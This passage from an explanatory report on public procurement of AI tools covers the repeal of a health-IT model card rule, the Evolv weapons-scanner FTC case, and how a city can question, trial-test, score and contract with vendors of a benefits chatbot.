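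The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the requirement, has now repealed it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains that the office had proposed to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model card requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026.

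ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic agrees about clinicians but replies that the cards' main readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. A large majority of public comments also opposed the repeal.

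Nonalgorithmic seems right that counting clinicians' clicks measures the wrong readers, because a purchasing committee can refuse to buy a sepsis alert, while a nurse can't return it to its maker. Still, the case for the cards would be stronger if someone had counted the tools that hospitals rejected or changed after reading a card. For now, a hospital that wants the 31 items has to put them in its contract, which will work less well for small hospitals than for large ones.

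### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sold schools an AI scanner as an alternative to metal detectors. Pupils would walk through without emptying their bags, and the scanner would flag weapons while ignoring harmless things such as laptops.

In 2021, a security research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner. The BBC later reported that it had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%), and that this result appeared in a private version of the test report but not in the public one. The sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 22% to 63%. Even a 22% miss rate would have worried a school buying the scanner partly to keep out knives.

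In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the FTC later alleged that the false alarm rate then reached 50%. At that rate, staff would have to check about 500 of every 1,000 students who arrived without weapons.

The FTC accused Evolv in November 2024 of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The settlement order bars the company from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour costs. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, many of which ran for several years. Evolv paid no fine and said the case was about past marketing language, not the value of its system.

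A school could have exposed the gap by asking, "At the sensitivity setting we will use, how many knives did the scanner miss, out of how many tested, and how often did it stop people with no weapon?" The setting matters because making a scanner more sensitive can catch more knives but also stop more people with no weapon. Asking about knives separately matters because a good result for guns can hide a bad one for knives. Asking only whether an independent laboratory had tested the scanner would not have exposed the gap, because the true answer was yes.

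If the company had refused to answer, staff could have tested a demonstration unit in an afternoon by walking through it with kitchen knives and laptops. The city can similarly ask its vendor for the share of wrong answers together with the share of refusals.

### Screen by use and ask for little

The city should decide which purchases to review by what the tool will do, not by what it costs. Three questions are enough:

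- Will residents see what it produces?
- Will staff rely on it for decisions about a person?
- Will it receive residents' data?

One yes answer should lead to a review, even if the tool is free, donated or part of a software update. The reviewer needs the authority to stop the purchase. Otherwise, a vendor can ignore the review and still make the sale.

For the benefits assistant, the officer then sends the vendor a short request:

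1. The exact model and version, and everything the vendor has added to it.
2. The share of wrong answers and refusals for each benefit and language, with the number of questions and ten samples.
3. The test reports for the last three updates.
4. The five worst errors the vendor knows of, and how it fixed them.
5. The full report behind any certificate.

The vendor may answer in confidence. Before sending the request, the officer writes down which answers would raise the score and which would lower it. Otherwise, the officer could end up like the privacy specialist who received a number and had no idea whether it was good. If no answer to a question would change the score, the officer can delete the question.

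### Test before signing

Vendors usually give access only after the city signs, so the request for proposals should require bidders to offer a trial. The city could also sign a small paid contract for the trial alone.

The city collects 400 real questions from residents, with names removed, and two benefits caseworkers agree on the right answers. If the assistant covers ten benefits, the city could ask 120 questions each on housing support and disability allowance, which together account for 60% of the money in the earlier example, and 20 on each of the other eight. Asking 40 on every benefit would waste effort, though 20 questions will reveal only gross failures. About 40 of the 400 should be in Somali, to match the share of residents who speak it.

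The caseworkers grade the answers without knowing which vendor produced them. At three minutes an answer, grading two vendors' assistants would take about 40 hours. That is a lot of staff time for a small city, but years of wrong answers about housing support would be much worse.

### Score contents more than possession

The officer can now combine the documents and the trial in one score. The weights below are only a suggestion.

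| Evidence | For having it | For what it contains | What earns the larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration or certificate | 2 | 3 | It covers the team that builds the assistant, and the vendor shows its pass marks and results |
| Model or system card | 1 | 4 | It matches the model, version, safeguards and languages the city will use |
| Vendor's own error rates | 0 | 15 | They come with the method, the number of questions and samples |
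| Outside test or audit | 1 | 9 | The city sees the full report and knows who paid for it |
| Records of updates and errors | 0 | 10 | The vendor has a dated test report for every recent update |
| The city's own trial | – | 55 | Few wrong answers |

A vendor that has every document but explains none of them gets 4 points out of 100. In the trial, an assistant starts with 55 points and loses 11 for each percentage point of wrong answers, so it has none left at the city's limit of 5%.

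Suppose a large vendor sends all the documents. Its card matches the product, but it refuses to share error rates or the audit report, and its update records are patchy. A small vendor has no certificate or outside audit, but it answers the other requests well.

| | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Having the documents | 4 | 1 |
| Contents of the card | 4 | 4 |
| Error rates | 0 | 12 |
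| Records of updates and errors | 2 | 8 |
| Trial | 11 (4% wrong) | 33 (2% wrong) |
| **Total** | **21** | **58** |

A checklist that gave 10 points for each of the three kinds of document would have put the large vendor ahead by 30 to 10.

The large vendor's assistant gave 16 wrong answers out of 400 in the trial and the small vendor's gave 8, but two equally good assistants would differ by that much about one time in ten. The 5% limit is a more serious problem for the large vendor. Its 16 errors are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the trial hasn't shown that its assistant is within the limit. The small vendor's assistant probably is, since eight errors are compatible with a rate of up to about 3.6%.

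A high total score can also include a serious failure, so the city needs minimum requirements too. An assistant that gets a quarter of the Somali questions wrong shouldn't win just because it did well in English. The city could reject it, or buy it for English and Spanish only and send Somali speakers to a person.

### Contract terms that make false statements expensive

The contract can raise the price of an untrue answer.

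| Term | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Warranty | At most 5% wrong answers on fresh questions each quarter, with a refund if it does clearly worse |
| Notice of changes | Two weeks' warning of a new model, system prompt or set of benefit rules, with test results; one day for urgent fixes |
| Audit rights | The city's tester may test the live page unannounced and read the vendor's test records |
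| Incident reporting | A report within 72 hours when the vendor finds an error that may have reached several residents |
| Exit | The city may switch the assistant off at once, leave without a fee after two failed quarters, and take its data |

The warranty does the most to separate good vendors from bad ones. Suppose the city pays $75,000 a quarter and gets $30,000 back if more than 7% of 400 answers are wrong. The gap between 5% and 7% allows for bad luck. A vendor whose true error rate is exactly 5% would fail about 3% of the time and lose about $3,600 a year on average, while one at 12% would fail nearly every quarter and lose about $120,000 a year. As in Spence's job market example, the promise costs the bad vendor far more than the good one. If a vendor claims 4% but won't sign, the officer has a reason to doubt the claim.

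Some vendors will raise their price to cover the risk, and a few in financial trouble may sign anything. Holding back part of each payment until the test is done is safer than chasing a refund later. The test also needs new questions each quarter, because the vendor could otherwise fix only the answers to the old ones.

The city should ask for advance notice of all changes to the assistant, including those the vendor considers harmless. GSA's wording doesn't cover those, and its seven-day limit appears to let a vendor report a harmful change after making it. If residents hold a million conversations a year with the assistant, about 19,000 take place in seven days. Advance notice would let the city run its questions on the new version before residents use it.

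The contract should identify the statements that payment depends on. OMB tells agencies to mark the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which helps agencies end a contract when a vendor won't correct a violation. This label may also help in court, because under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a federal payment can owe three times the government's loss. Many states have similar laws. A court can still decide that a statement wasn't material, even if the contract says it was.

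Exit terms matter because cities find it hard to stop using AI products. Some of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed couldn't switch off AI features built into software their city needed every day. New York's chatbot stayed online long after reporters had exposed its errors. GSA's clause favors vendors on one point by capping what they owe for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. A city might accept a similar cap in return for the right to leave quickly.

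These terms work only if the city keeps its own records. A pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, shows what such records can reveal. In the pilot, called WISeR, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. That figure shows how much the result depends on human review, information that a vendor's brochure wouldn't include. It isn't an error rate, because the system may be designed to pass doubtful cases to clinicians. The city can get similar information by logging every answer that its staff correct.

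### Small vendors and boilerplate answers

All of this takes vendors' time, and small vendors have less to spare. If 50 cities each send a different questionnaire that takes 20 hours to fill in, a vendor that bids in every city spends 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. A large company can give this work to a dedicated department. ONC made a similar argument about burden, and the health department estimates that its whole deregulatory rule will save $1.55 billion.

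A shared form such as the AI FactSheet reduces repetition because a vendor can fill it in once. But it also encourages stock answers, since vendors learn which phrases score well and a language model can now write forty pages of them in minutes. A longer questionnaire could easily produce more of the general disclaimers already found in many model cards.

The officer can reduce both problems by cutting every question that a vendor with a bad assistant could truthfully answer the same way as a vendor with a good one. Both could say yes to "Do you take accuracy seriously?" and "Do you have a testing policy?", but they would have to give different answers to "How many of your last 400 housing answers were wrong?" This might cut the questionnaire from eighty questions to five, which suits a small vendor that knows its product well.

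The scoring table already helps small vendors, because an expensive certificate is worth at most 5 points and the city pays for the trial. The warranty is harder on them, because a $30,000 refund hurts a company of six people far more than a multinational. The city could set a lower refund for small vendors and rely more on its right to leave the contract, but it could then infer less about the assistant from the vendor's promise.

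Cities could help most by sharing their trial results. A vendor that did well on one city's 400 questions could show the results to the next city, which would need to test only the benefits and languages that differ. Piggyback contracts already let cities reuse each other's prices, and a city that piggybacks could ask for the trial results and add its own exit terms. It would still have to check the assistant's answers against local rules, because an assistant that gives one city's income limits correctly every time can be wrong about its neighbour's.
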